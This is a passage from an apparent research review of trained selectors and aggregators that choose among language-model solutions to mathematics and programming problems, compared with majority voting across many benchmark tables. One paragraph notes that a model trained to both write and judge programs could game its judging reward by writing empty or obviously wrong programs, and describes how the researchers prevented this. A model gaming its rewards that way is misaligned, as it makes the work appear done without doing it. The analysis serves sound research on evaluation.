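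A model can also learn pairwise judging while it learns to solve problems. Singh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 24,000 programming problems, with four attempts at solving and four at judging for each problem. When judging, the model read two of its own programs and gave each a mark, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. A mark earned a reward only if it was within 0.2 of the true value, which was 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. For example, marking a correct program 0.9 earned a reward of 0.9, while marking it 0.7 earned nothing.

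Without the strict threshold, the judge learned to give every program a middling mark. Another failure can arise only when the same network writes and judges the programs. A model rewarded for recognising wrong programs can make that task easy by writing empty or obviously wrong ones. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

The baseline model used all eight attempts for solving, twice as many as the joint model, yet the joint model solved more problems with a single sample. It led by 2.9 points on a 279-problem version of LiveCodeBench, by 2.7 points on a newer 131-problem version, and by 8.7 points, or about 14 problems, on the 165 problems of CodeContests. These coding results are the largest gains in solving that any of the joint-training studies found.

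On one of the LiveCodeBench sets, most of the joint model's advantage came from writing better programs. When both models used the same pairwise method to choose among their own programs, the joint model led by 3.6 points, only a little more than its lead without selection. Whether its choices would beat a majority vote is unknown, because a vote over programs is not possible.

### Does a model miss the same errors twice?

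A model that misreads a question while solving it may misread it again while judging the answer. If this always happened, a model could never correct a wrong majority vote over its own answers, but QwQ corrected some. The vote over its 64 solutions was wrong on 81 of the 256 problems, and for 43 of those 81, at least one solution was correct. QwQ's own choices were right on 12 more problems than the vote, so it must have corrected the vote on at least 12 of the 43.

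A model can sometimes recognise a correct solution that it rarely writes. In one example from Singh and colleagues, only one of 16 programs written by a small Qwen3 model was correct. When the model graded each program separately, it gave the correct one 8 out of 10 and a wrong one 10. When it compared the programs in pairs, it ranked the correct one first. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

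Other results better fit the worry that a model will repeat its own errors when it judges its own work. In Ma and Zhang's experiments, eight fresh attempts by the same model confirmed a wrong vote 31% of the time. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports a more direct test, in which Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B were both trained to mark solutions written by Qwen3-1.7B as correct or incorrect. Training raised the larger model's accuracy as a judge by 10 points but hardly changed that of the smaller model, which was marking its own work.

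The judges also supplied the rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B to solve problems, in place of an answer key. Before this training, its average single-sample accuracy on five contests was 35.2%. Accuracy rose to 38.8% with rewards from a copy of itself that had not been trained to judge, so the model's judgments of its own work were somewhat useful. Training the copy to judge first gave a slightly lower score, 37.8%. With rewards from the larger model, accuracy rose to 41.9%, or 43.4% if that model had been trained to judge.

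We can't tell from these numbers whether the small model was the worse judge because it has the same blind spots when writing and judging, or because it is a weak judge in general. The better judge was both a different model and almost 19 times larger. A fair test would compare self-judging with judging by a different model that solves problems equally well. The small model's failure to improve also conflicts with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3% with training. That model started from a lower level, so Qwen3-1.7B may have had less left to learn.

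RL-trained GenSelect and AggLM are also built on Qwen3-1.7B, and both improved with training. They take several solutions as input at once, so their success fits the evidence that comparing solutions is easier than grading them individually.

### Does training make the candidates too similar?

A selector can help only if the candidates differ. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards every correct attempt equally, which tends to concentrate the model's attempts on whichever approach works most often. Training one model to both write and judge candidates could therefore make it a better solver but reduce the variety among the candidates it selects from.

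*Reasoning over mathematical objects* tests this with ParaGator, which trains one network both to write candidates and to aggregate them. The aggregator always trains on candidates from the current version of the network. Its reward depends on whether its final answer is correct, while the reward for writing candidates depends on whether the group contains a correct answer.

A correct attempt earns 1. A wrong attempt earns the probability that k − 1 other attempts, drawn at random from the same group, include a correct one. If W of the N attempts in the group are wrong, this is

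reward for a wrong attempt = 1 − C(W − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take k = 4 and a group of eight. If one attempt is correct, each wrong one earns 1 − 20/35, or 0.43. If three are correct, each wrong one earns 1 − 4/35, or 0.89. Training therefore pushes hard towards correct answers while they are scarce. Once a few attempts succeed, right and wrong attempts earn nearly the same, and there is little pressure for the others to copy them.

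The next table compares the average accuracy of five versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model across HMMT, AIME, the Brown University Math Olympiad and OlympiadBench. In each round of aggregation, the model reads a set of its own answers and writes new ones, which become the candidates for the next round.

| Training | Single sample | Pass@4 | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
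| None | 15.5% | 25.7% | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| Solving only | 24.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| Aggregating only | 19.7% | 27.4% | 25.5% | 31.5% |
| Both, with ordinary rewards | 24.9% | 33.2% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| ParaGator | 26.2% | 37.2% | 30.3% | 34.0% |

The pass@4 figures for the last two rows are recalculated from the results on the four sets. The published table leaves out the average for joint training with ordinary rewards and prints that row's 33.2% as ParaGator's.

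Training on solving slightly reduced the variety of the answers. Four samples beat one by 10.3 points before training and by 8.6 points after it. With ParaGator the difference grew to 11.1 points, and single-sample accuracy was also slightly higher, so the greater variety did not lower accuracy.

Learning to aggregate did not improve solving in this experiment. Joint training with ordinary rewards gave the same average single-sample accuracy as training on solving alone, which agrees with AggLM's multitask result. ParaGator's extra 1.2 points came with the change in the reward for candidates.

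ParaGator's advantage was smaller when training started from a model that already followed instructions well. On three contests, its single-sample accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 54.2% for training on solving alone, but after aggregation its accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 58.8%. On 2,558 science and mathematics problems, ParaGator scored 58.1% after aggregation, slightly below the 58.7% for joint training with ordinary rewards.

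The ParaGator experiments include no majority-vote score for the trained model's own samples, which is the comparison that matters most for this report. The researchers did find that aggregation beat voting for two other 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that had no training in aggregation.

Raising the temperature is a simpler way to increase variety, but it had little effect. For one of those models, raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 left single-sample accuracy at about 66%, while pass@k rose from 81.0% to 81.7% and accuracy after aggregation rose from 74.1% to 75.2%.

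Repeated aggregation can also reduce variety among the candidates, even if training does not. Singh and colleagues found that on programming problems, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate fell with every round, for both gpt-oss-20b and a small Qwen3 model. Each round rewrites the whole pool, so a correct answer that only one candidate contains can disappear. Pairwise selection does not rewrite the candidates. When the researchers used it on AIME 2025 to discard the weaker half of the pool after every second round, accuracy reached 93.3% sooner than it reached a similar level with repeated aggregation alone.

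## Does the selector choose, count votes, or solve the problem again?

A trained selector mostly returns an answer that at least one candidate already contains, and it beats majority voting when it picks a correct answer that is not the most common one. Solving the problem again seems to add little. At least for SSA, part of the reported gain probably comes from formatting rather than judging. SSA seems to rewrite some of the candidates' correct answers from a form the grading program cannot read into one it can.

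### What each explanation predicts

A correct answer alone doesn't show whether the selector compared the solutions and recognised a sound one (choosing), picked the most common answer (counting), or worked the problem out for itself (solving again). These explanations predict different results when majority voting fails.

| Case | Choosing | Counting | Solving again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is in the minority | Right, if the selector recognises the sound working | Wrong | Right as often as a fresh attempt |
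| No candidate has the correct answer | Wrong | Wrong | Right as often as a fresh attempt |
| A candidate has the correct answer, but the grading program cannot read it | Right only if the selector restates the answer readably | Right only if that answer is the most common and the selector restates it | Right as often as a fresh attempt |

In the running example, where the correct answer is 42, a selector that only counts votes always returns 40. A selector that solves the problem again returns 42 about three times in eight if it is as good at the problem as the generator, and one that chooses well returns 42 every time.

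A selector could also combine sound steps from several wrong candidates. This would look like solving the problem again, but it should succeed more often than a fresh attempt. Researchers looking for evidence of combining therefore need to know how often a fresh attempt succeeds.

### SSA's answers mostly come from the candidates

Qi and colleagues checked whether each answer from the 3-billion-parameter SSA matched one of its candidates. The table gives percentages of all questions in each test set.

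| Test set | SSA correct | Correct, matches a candidate | Correct, matches no candidate | Wrong, although a candidate was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.3 | 87.7 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| MATH | 79.2 | 75.6 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 5.0 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.8 | 34.9 | 4.9 | 8.0 |

Between 88% and 100% of the correct answers matched a candidate. Qi and colleagues read the rest and attributed most of the mismatches to the program failing to extract candidates' answers because of their format. The GSM8K figures support this explanation. The matching found a correct candidate for 90.2% of questions, while the oracle score was 95.5%. This 5.3-point gap is almost as large as the 5.5 points of apparently new answers, so nearly all of those answers may be copies that the matching missed.

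The split is only approximate. The MATH row agrees with SSA's results for 15 candidates, not the stated five. On AMC and AIME, the matching found correct candidates more often than the oracle did.

On the AIME 2024 questions where no candidate was correct, SSA gave 15 answers that appeared in none of the candidates. All 15 were wrong, as one would expect from a small model that cannot solve these problems itself.

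Two further experiments tested whether SSA needs to reason or can work from the candidates' answers alone. In one, Qi and colleagues trained a version that states its answer without writing any reasoning. With five candidates, this lowered average accuracy by 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3 points for the three sizes of SSA. A small model can rarely solve a competition problem without writing anything down, so solving again cannot explain most of SSA's accuracy. The small loss is less surprising because the ordinary SSA had already learned to write almost no reasoning. Some individual results changed more than the averages. For example, the middle-sized version fell from 71.6% to 63.2% on MATH.

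In the other experiment, Qi and colleagues cut the last 10% off every candidate, which usually removes the final answer. Average accuracy fell from 56.1% to 34.5%, and on AIME 2024 it fell to zero. A version that had supervised training before reinforcement learning fell less, from 54.8% to 47.1%. They conclude that SSA can produce answers as well as copy them, since pure copying would score 0%.

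That conclusion is reasonable, but the test makes it easy to produce an answer. A solution missing its last tenth may already state the result or need only one more step of arithmetic. In one published example, the selector finished a long sum of cubes and reached 3159, a number that none of the shortened solutions contained. Finishing an existing calculation takes much less ability than solving the problem. To distinguish these abilities, Qi and colleagues would have had to measure how often SSA succeeds with no candidates.

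### Scores above the oracle

With five candidates from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SSA scored 82.8% on MATH, while the oracle scored 81.8%. A method that only picks candidates cannot do this. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, write the accuracy of such a method as a product:

final accuracy = oracle accuracy × probability of picking a correct candidate when there is one

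For SSA, that probability would have to be 82.8/81.8, or 101%.

SSA answered five more of the 500 problems correctly than the oracle. If it ever missed a correct candidate, it must have solved more than five problems outside the oracle's count, because each miss offsets one of those extra correct answers. Another version of SSA scored 83.6%, nine questions above the oracle.

Solving the problems again probably doesn't explain how SSA beat the oracle, because even the 0.5-billion-parameter version did so, by three questions. A model that small is unlikely to solve problems that a model 64 times larger had failed five times. But it could easily copy a correct answer into a cleaner form, and its training reward depended on the program accepting its answer.

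The same answer in MATH can often be written in several ways. One problem asks for the polar coordinates of a point, and a model can write the answer as (3, π/2), as "3, pi/2" or in typesetting code. If the extraction program cannot read a candidate's answer, the candidate counts as wrong for the single-sample score, the vote and the oracle, so all three baselines come out too low. If it reads two forms of the same answer as different, they split the vote. In either case, part of SSA's gain over the vote comes from formatting, and a better extraction program would give voting the same improvement without a trained selector.

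A comparison across studies suggests that this part could be large. In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems. They measured a single-sample accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 64.0% for Qi and colleagues. A vote over four samples scored 79.4%, higher than both SSA with five candidates (76.8%) and SSA's oracle (78.0%). On OlympiadBench, the vote scored 43.5% in one study and 31.0% in the other, and SSA scored 39.8%. On AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number, the two single-sample scores differed by only about one question.

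Different prompts, length limits or sampling settings could also have caused these differences. Still, SSA's 8.6-point lead over the vote on MATH is probably larger than the gain from its judging.

Other studies confirm that extraction can change results a great deal. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify, a common rule-based checker, and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer was correct. According to human labels, o3 was right in 94% of them. The answers included matrices and equations, which are harder to check than most contest answers.

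Ma and colleagues changed the candidate solutions but not the selector. Their method completes unfinished solutions and rewrites answers in the required form. It raised a small model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 5.6% to 19.2%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of the original candidates evidently had no usable answer. Part of the gain came from extra computation, because the generator writes the missing endings.

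### AggLM gains where the candidates disagree

A selector that only counted votes would always match the majority vote. AggLM matches it only when the candidates mostly agree, so it must be doing something else when they disagree. When they agree, choosing, counting and solving again would usually give the same answer, so the result fits all three explanations.

On AIME 2024, AggLM scores about 20 points higher than a single sample from the generator, and solving the problem again from scratch explains little of that lead. Zhao and colleagues report that AggLM writes an average of about 3,000 tokens per answer on that contest, while the generator uses about 10,000 to solve a problem.

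AggLM sometimes finds an answer that none of its candidates contains. In the earlier example, it answered 510 when given eight wrong candidates. That problem depends on the area of a triangular region in space, and AggLM found the region's three corners and calculated the area itself.

This example shows that AggLM can do it, but not whether the candidates helped. The written solution works through the geometry from the beginning, so it could be a successful fresh attempt. Zhao and colleagues did not report how often this happens, or how often the same model solves such problems without candidates.

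### Comparing the selector with a fresh attempt

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, ran the missing comparison on an untrained selector, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model read four of its own solutions to problems from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 and wrote a new answer. In separate runs, it saw only the four final answers or only the problem. Farmanfarmaian used the answer key to build sets of candidates with a known number correct.

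| Correct candidates out of four | Reads the solutions | Reads only the answers | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| One | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 71.0% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When no candidate was correct, the model still got 15.5% of problems right, but it did better without seeing the candidates, so this is weak evidence that it skilfully combines partial solutions. The difference barely passed the corrected significance test and depends on about 20 problems where the two methods scored differently. When one candidate was correct, reading the candidates helped by 24 points on average, as expected if the model chooses among them, but this gain was not significant. When two or more were correct, majority voting scored highest, but its lead over the selector could be chance.

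The 27.7% is probably higher than a fresh attempt would score on all-wrong sets in ordinary use, because Farmanfarmaian could build an all-wrong set for a problem that the model often solves. In practice, such sets come mostly from problems that it seldom solves. The loss from reading wrong candidates came almost entirely from problems that the model had solved at least once in 24 attempts.

Wrong candidates may reduce accuracy because the model tends to adopt answers it sees. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the candidates with solutions to unrelated problems, accuracy fell by 16 points compared with a fresh attempt. Of the 192 wrong responses, 104 gave an answer from one of the unrelated solutions. A match with a candidate is therefore weak evidence that the model chose carefully. Some matches are also coincidences. In fresh attempts at the all-wrong problems, 37% of the wrong answers on AIME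 and 51% on HMMT matched a candidate the model had never seen.

The model could combine partial results when the task was simple. In an artificial test, one wrong candidate supplied one number, another supplied a second, and the answer was their sum. The model got 76.7% of these right with the candidates and none without them.

How answers were extracted mattered here too. In a repeat of the experiment that graded the first answer in each response, reading the solutions beat reading only the answers by 16.1 points when two or more candidates were correct. Grading the last answer instead reduced the advantage to 0.8 points, because the first answer the program extracted was often an intermediate value.

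These results come from a model that was not trained to select, so they may not hold for AggLM or SSA. GSR-7B, the trained aggregator in *Learning to Refine*, scored 60.2% when one of four candidates was correct, while majority voting scored 18.8%. When none was correct, GSR-7B scored 5.9%. It could have reached those correct answers by combining candidates, solving the problem again, or both, and there is no score for a fresh attempt to compare with.

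### Why an index makes the cleanest test

RL-trained GenSelect returns only a candidate's number, so it cannot submit a new answer or fix an unreadable one. Its gains over majority voting must come from picking different candidates than the vote does. Toshniwal and colleagues chose this design partly because Qi and colleagues had found that SSA mostly copies candidate answers.

GenSelect and AggLM each closed about a third of the oracle gap, so picking alone can produce gains about as large as AggLM's. This doesn't prove that AggLM only picks, since the two were tested on different samples.

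A selector that outputs a candidate's index could still solve the problem again in its written reasoning and then look for a candidate with the same answer, or it could rely partly on counting votes. If the program counts two forms of one answer separately, the index selector gains an advantage over majority voting that a better program would remove.

Other comparisons between picking an answer and writing a new one give mixed results. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a model that judged whole solutions to visual puzzles solved seven more than a majority vote, in each case by picking a minority answer. Letting it write new solutions added one more. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that picking did poorly on open-ended research tasks, where the useful material was spread over several attempts.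 Picking came closer to matching a newly written answer on search tasks, where each attempt was clearly right or wrong, as in contest mathematics.

Models not trained to select may be better at writing an answer than at picking one. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) found that for Llama 3 8B, the advantage of writing a new answer over picking one grew when only one of three candidates was correct.

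### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest way to test whether the selector counts votes is to show it each distinct answer once, with one solution for each. In the running example, it would see one path to 40, one to 42 and one to 17. A selector that relies on counts would have to guess and would return 42 a third of the time, while one that reads the working should do nearly as well as before. *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a selector for database questions that merges identical answers in this way and lists separately how many runs produced each. Running such a selector with and without the counts would measure how much it depends on them.

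Running the trained selector on the problem alone, with the same output length limit, would test whether it solves the problem again. Nobody has published this test for SSA, and the closest figures for AggLM are the generator's own scores.

Researchers could remove the effect of formatting by rewriting every candidate's final answer in one standard form before computing the vote, the oracle and the selector's score. If SSA's lead on MATH shrank and its score fell below the oracle's, formatting would explain the anomaly. This step should come first, because merging identical answers also depends on recognising that they are identical.

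Another control would give the selector only the final answers, without the reasoning, which reverses Qi and colleagues' truncation test. If the selector judges the solutions, it should then lose most of its lead over majority voting.

All these tests should shuffle the candidates and average over several orders. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that the later a correct option appears in a list, the less often the model switches to it from an earlier one it preferred. With a fixed order, a selector could appear to choose well or badly only because of the correct candidate's position.

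## Does the skill carry over to candidates from other models and to other numbers of candidates?

Selectors trained on one small Qwen model's solutions also beat the majority vote on solutions from larger Qwen models, usually by a few percentage points. Their lead was smaller on solutions from another model family. The selectors also work with more candidates than they trained on, although one of them gained less from the extra candidates than the vote did. All the mathematics tests of trained selectors below used open generators with at most 32 billion parameters.

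### Why the source of the candidates matters

A selector learns to spot the errors that its training generator makes. Suppose the generator's usual error in the running example is to leave out a case, which gives 40 instead of 42. Training then rewards the selector for checking that every case is covered. Another generator might cover every case but make an algebra error, which this check would miss.

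A stronger generator also produces a larger share of correct candidates. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B is right 76% of the time with a single sample. RL-trained GenSelect was trained only on sets in which at most half the candidates were correct, so it could have learned to avoid the most common answer, which would lower its accuracy when most candidates are correct.

The mix of correct and incorrect candidates also affects the comparison with voting, even if the selector is equally skilled. For example, the untrained model Farmanfarmaian tested easily beat the vote when one of four solutions was correct, but not when two or more were.

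*Reasoning over mathematical objects* gives one reason to expect a selector to do worse on candidates from other models. It found that a judge trained on solutions from the model it would later judge did better than a judge trained on solutions from elsewhere. That judge supplied rewards for training another model and did not pick final answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about selectors.

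### Stronger generators from the same family

RL-trained GenSelect and AggLM were both trained on solutions from Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows their results with eight candidates from larger Qwen3 models. The untrained selector is Qwen3-1.7B with only a prompt.

| Selector | Generator | Test set | Single sample | Majority vote | Untrained selector | Trained selector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
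| GenSelect | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 72.1% | 80.0% | 74.6% | 80.8% | 86.7% |
| GenSelect | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 61.7% | 72.6% | 63.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| GenSelect | Qwen3-4B | HMMT 2025 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 42.9% | 55.4% | 60.0% |
| GenSelect | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 76.3% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| GenSelect | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 69.2% | 76.7% | 72.9% | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| GenSelect | Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 40.4% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 56.7% |
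| AggLM | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 74.2% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| AggLM | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 69.3% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| AggLM | Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 41.6% | 44.6% | 48.6% | 53.0% | 61.7% |
| AggLM | Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 46.0% | 56.4% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.5% |

The trained selector beat majority voting in all ten rows. The rows share the same few contests, so they are not ten independent results. The AIME leads are all small, and AggLM's 0.8-point lead on AIME 2024 is about a quarter of one problem.

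On Qwen3-8B's candidates, AggLM beat majority voting by an average of 3.6 points and GenSelect by 3.3, compared with 4.1 and 4.8 on the training generator. Qwen3-8B is a stronger generator, so it leaves a smaller oracle gap. AggLM closed 41% of the total gap and GenSelect 43%, compared with 34% for each on the training generator. On Qwen3-4B's candidates, GenSelect closed only 25%.

On HMMT 2025, at least one of Qwen3-8B's eight candidates was correct on 17 of the 30 problems, and over eight runs GenSelect chose a correct one in 135 of 136 chances. With Qwen3-1.7B's candidates, it did so in 87 of 128. But the task was also easier with Qwen3-8B, because where a correct candidate existed, a random pick would have been right 71% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen3-1.7B. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that the selector learned a general notion of solution quality. The scores fit that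 conclusion, but they would also rise if the selector had learned something cruder and the candidate sets were easier.

Training still helped on the new candidates, but less than on those from the training generator. It raised GenSelect's accuracy over the prompted model by 5 to 13 points, down from 10 to 16, and AggLM's by 2 to 4 points, down from 4 to 7. On HMMT 2024, prompting alone gave nearly half of AggLM's 8.4-point lead over majority voting. On the two AIME contests, the prompted model scored about 2 points below majority voting, and the trained model scored about 1 point above it.

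Anyone who generates solutions with Qwen3-8B can also prompt it to choose among them. Without any training as a selector, it scored 86.3%, 78.3% and 55.8% on the three GenSelect contests, practically the same as the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model.

GSR, the aggregator in *Learning to Refine*, gives similar evidence with larger models. It learns by imitating a stronger teacher model, both in solving problems and in writing a better solution after reading four candidates. Wang and colleagues trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on candidates all from the 7-billion-parameter version, then had each model aggregate four of its own solutions. On AIME 2024, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 68.1%, compared with 56.7% for majority voting. On AIME 2025, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 67.3%, compared with 59.2% for majority voting.

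The new candidates differed more from the training candidates than the model sizes suggest. The model that generated the training candidates solved 13% of AIME 2024 problems with a single sample, while the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 49%. Since the trained models had also practised solving problems, some of the gain may come from solving the problem again rather than from selecting among the candidates.

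### Candidates written without long reasoning

Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or write a solution straight away. Zhao and colleagues trained AggLM on solutions that followed long reasoning, then tested it on eight solutions that the same 1.7-billion-parameter generator had written straight away. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the generator's accuracy when it reasons at length and answers once.

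| Test set | Single sample | Majority vote | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | Oracle | One sample with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 30.0% | 32.8% | 50.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 19.8% | 24.5% | 35.7% |
| HMMT 2024 | 6.3% | 8.8% | 16.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 22.5% |
| HMMT 2025 | 3.4% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 22.8% |

On candidates generated without reasoning, AggLM beats majority voting by an average of 7.5 points, a larger lead than on the kind of candidates it was trained on. Prompting an untrained aggregator already gives a lead of 6.3 points, so training added only 1.2. Even the untrained aggregator has an advantage over these candidates because it reasons before it answers.

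AggLM scored above the oracle on HMMT 2024, so some of its correct answers were probably not among the candidates. Yet it scored 5 to 21 points below the same generator reasoning at length on its own. After reading eight hasty solutions, the model evidently did not work through the problem as thoroughly as it does without them. This agrees with Farmanfarmaian's finding that wrong candidates can lower a model's accuracy below that of a fresh attempt.

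The reward-model results show that the ranking of methods can depend heavily on the generator. With Qwen3-1.7B's long-reasoning candidates, only one of Zhao and colleagues' 16 reward-model results beat majority voting. With Qwen3-8B's candidates none did, and with the hastily written candidates 14 did. They suggest that learned scorers help more when the generator's output is weak, as we would expect from the accounting of rescues and regressions.

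### A different model family

The tests so far used only Qwen models, which probably share much of their training data and make similar errors. Qi and colleagues also gave SSA, which had been trained on candidates from Qwen2.5-7B, five candidates from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the 3-billion-parameter SSA with majority voting and with the 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores every step.

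| Test set | Majority vote | SSA | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.0% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| MATH | 50.4% | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 35.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 17.7% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Average | 39.5% | 42.0% | 43.4% |

SSA's average lead over the majority vote was 2.5 points, down from 6.5 on Qwen candidates. It got 72 more of the 2,563 questions right than the vote did, down from 128 more. It lost to the vote on AMC 2023 by one question out of 40. The two smaller versions of SSA did worse there and led the vote by about a point or less on average.

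About half of the 72 questions came from MATH, where differences in answer format may inflate SSA's lead. The lead on OlympiadBench, which was nearly 9 points with Qwen candidates, shrank to 3.

SSA was ahead of the reward model by 3.2 points on average on Qwen candidates, but 1.4 points behind it on Llama candidates. Counted in questions, nearly all of the reward model's advantage on Llama candidates came from GSM8K. The reward model's much larger training set may have made it less dependent on one model's way of writing. This is a single comparison with one outside model, so the size of SSA's loss could be quite different for another model family.

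### More candidates, and fewer

Zhao and colleagues trained AggLM only on sets of eight candidates but tested it on smaller and larger sets from the same generator. Its accuracy rose with the number of candidates, and faster than that of majority voting. It was more accurate than majority voting at most set sizes. The untrained aggregator hardly improved with more candidates and often scored below majority voting.

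GSR was trained on sets of four candidates, and Wang and colleagues tested it on sets of 2 to 10. It stayed ahead of majority voting on larger sets and kept improving. With only two candidates, it scored 63.2% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 62.5% an oracle would get by picking a correct candidate whenever there was one, so it must have produced some correct answers that neither candidate contained.

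SSA, which was trained on sets of five candidates, is the exception. The next table shows the 3-billion-parameter version's lead over majority voting, in percentage points averaged over the same five test sets, and the effect of larger Qwen2.5 generators.

| Generator | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
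| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 3.7 |

SSA beat majority voting in every setting tested, so the skill carried over to stronger generators. But SSA's lead shrank as the number of candidates grew, and Qi and colleagues list weaker performance at around twenty candidates as a limitation. They suspect that small models cannot attend to so much text, or that training on long inputs is difficult.

The drop is smaller than the averages suggest. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, SSA's own average fell by 2.3 points between 15 and 20 candidates, mostly because it lost four questions on AMC 2023, a set of 40 that counts for a fifth of the average. Over all 2,563 questions, SSA got three more right with 20 candidates than with 15 when using that generator, and ten fewer when using the largest one.

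SSA's shrinking lead over the vote is a firmer result. Going from 5 candidates to 20 gave the vote 63 more correct answers and SSA only 33, which cut SSA's lead from 128 questions to 98. The vote started from a lower score and had more room to improve, but SSA also used the extra candidates poorly. At 20 candidates the oracle gap was about 15 points, and SSA closed only a seventh of it.

AggLM may cope better with long lists because it reasons at length, while SSA writes almost nothing and so has little opportunity to compare twenty solutions. Nobody has tested this explanation. Training on longer lists is not an easy fix, because SSA did worse after training on sets of eight.

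### Frontier models

A search of research preprints found no measurement from 2026 of selection among mathematics samples from the strongest commercial models, with or without a trained selector. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks or from cheaper models.

The closest test of a trained selector on a large generator uses web searches instead of mathematics. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) trained a small network to score completed searches, using links between runs that had opened the same document. The same trained network was applied to searches by a 30-billion-parameter model and by gpt-oss-120b, without adapting it to either. With 16 runs per question, it averaged 78.6% over three benchmarks, 3.1 points above majority voting. Mathematical solutions have no shared documents to link them, so this result is weak evidence of how AggLM or GenSelect would perform with a generator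 of that size.

Larger models may also need less training to select well. Wang and colleagues prompted untrained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to aggregate four of their own solutions to AIME problems. Models with at least about 14 billion parameters tended to beat majority voting by more than smaller ones did. Size mattered more than skill at solving the problems. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 54% of AIME 2024 problems on its own did slightly worse than the vote on average, while a 32-billion-parameter model that solved 19% beat it by 3.1 points.

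More recent models gain only a little from prompting. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 60 competition problems to five inexpensive reasoning models. Each model wrote three answers per problem and then picked one. The table leaves out eight cases with missing records.

| Model | Problems | At least one answer correct | Model's own choice correct | Vote correct |
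|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60 | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 60 | 38 | 30 | 31 |
| GLM-5 | 53 | 44 | 41 | 41 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59 | 42 | 35 | 34 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60 | 31 | 27 | 26 |
| All | 292 | 209 | 185 | 182 |

The models corrected ten of the majority vote's wrong answers and replaced seven of its correct answers with wrong ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.63). The net gain was 3 problems, out of the 27 that an oracle would have gained over the vote. None of the models was trained in selection, so a trained selector might do better on the same candidates. With Qwen3-Next, it would have had eight more correct answers to find.

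Yang and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but it answered each problem only once. It solved 57 of the 60, so even a perfect selector could add at most three problems on this test. Farmanfarmaian had the same difficulty with a far smaller model, a reasoning-trained version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Its candidates were all wrong on only three problems, and exactly one was correct on only two, which is too few to compare the methods. Testing selectors on frontier models will take problems that those models often get wrong, and many more than the 30 in a contest.

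## Does the skill carry over to tasks outside the training distribution?

Selectors trained on mathematics beat majority voting on harder mathematics, and they do slightly better than untrained selectors on programming problems. On general-knowledge questions, most versions of SSA scored below majority voting, and the best versions beat it by only one or two points. For images and open-ended writing, the evidence comes from untrained selectors.

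### What would count as transfer

A selector has carried its skill over to a new task if it beats both majority voting and an untrained selector there, using the same candidates. Majority voting takes almost no computation once the candidates exist, so there is no reason to use a selector that loses to it. Comparing the trained selector with an untrained one, ideally the same model with only a prompt, shows how much of the gain came from training.

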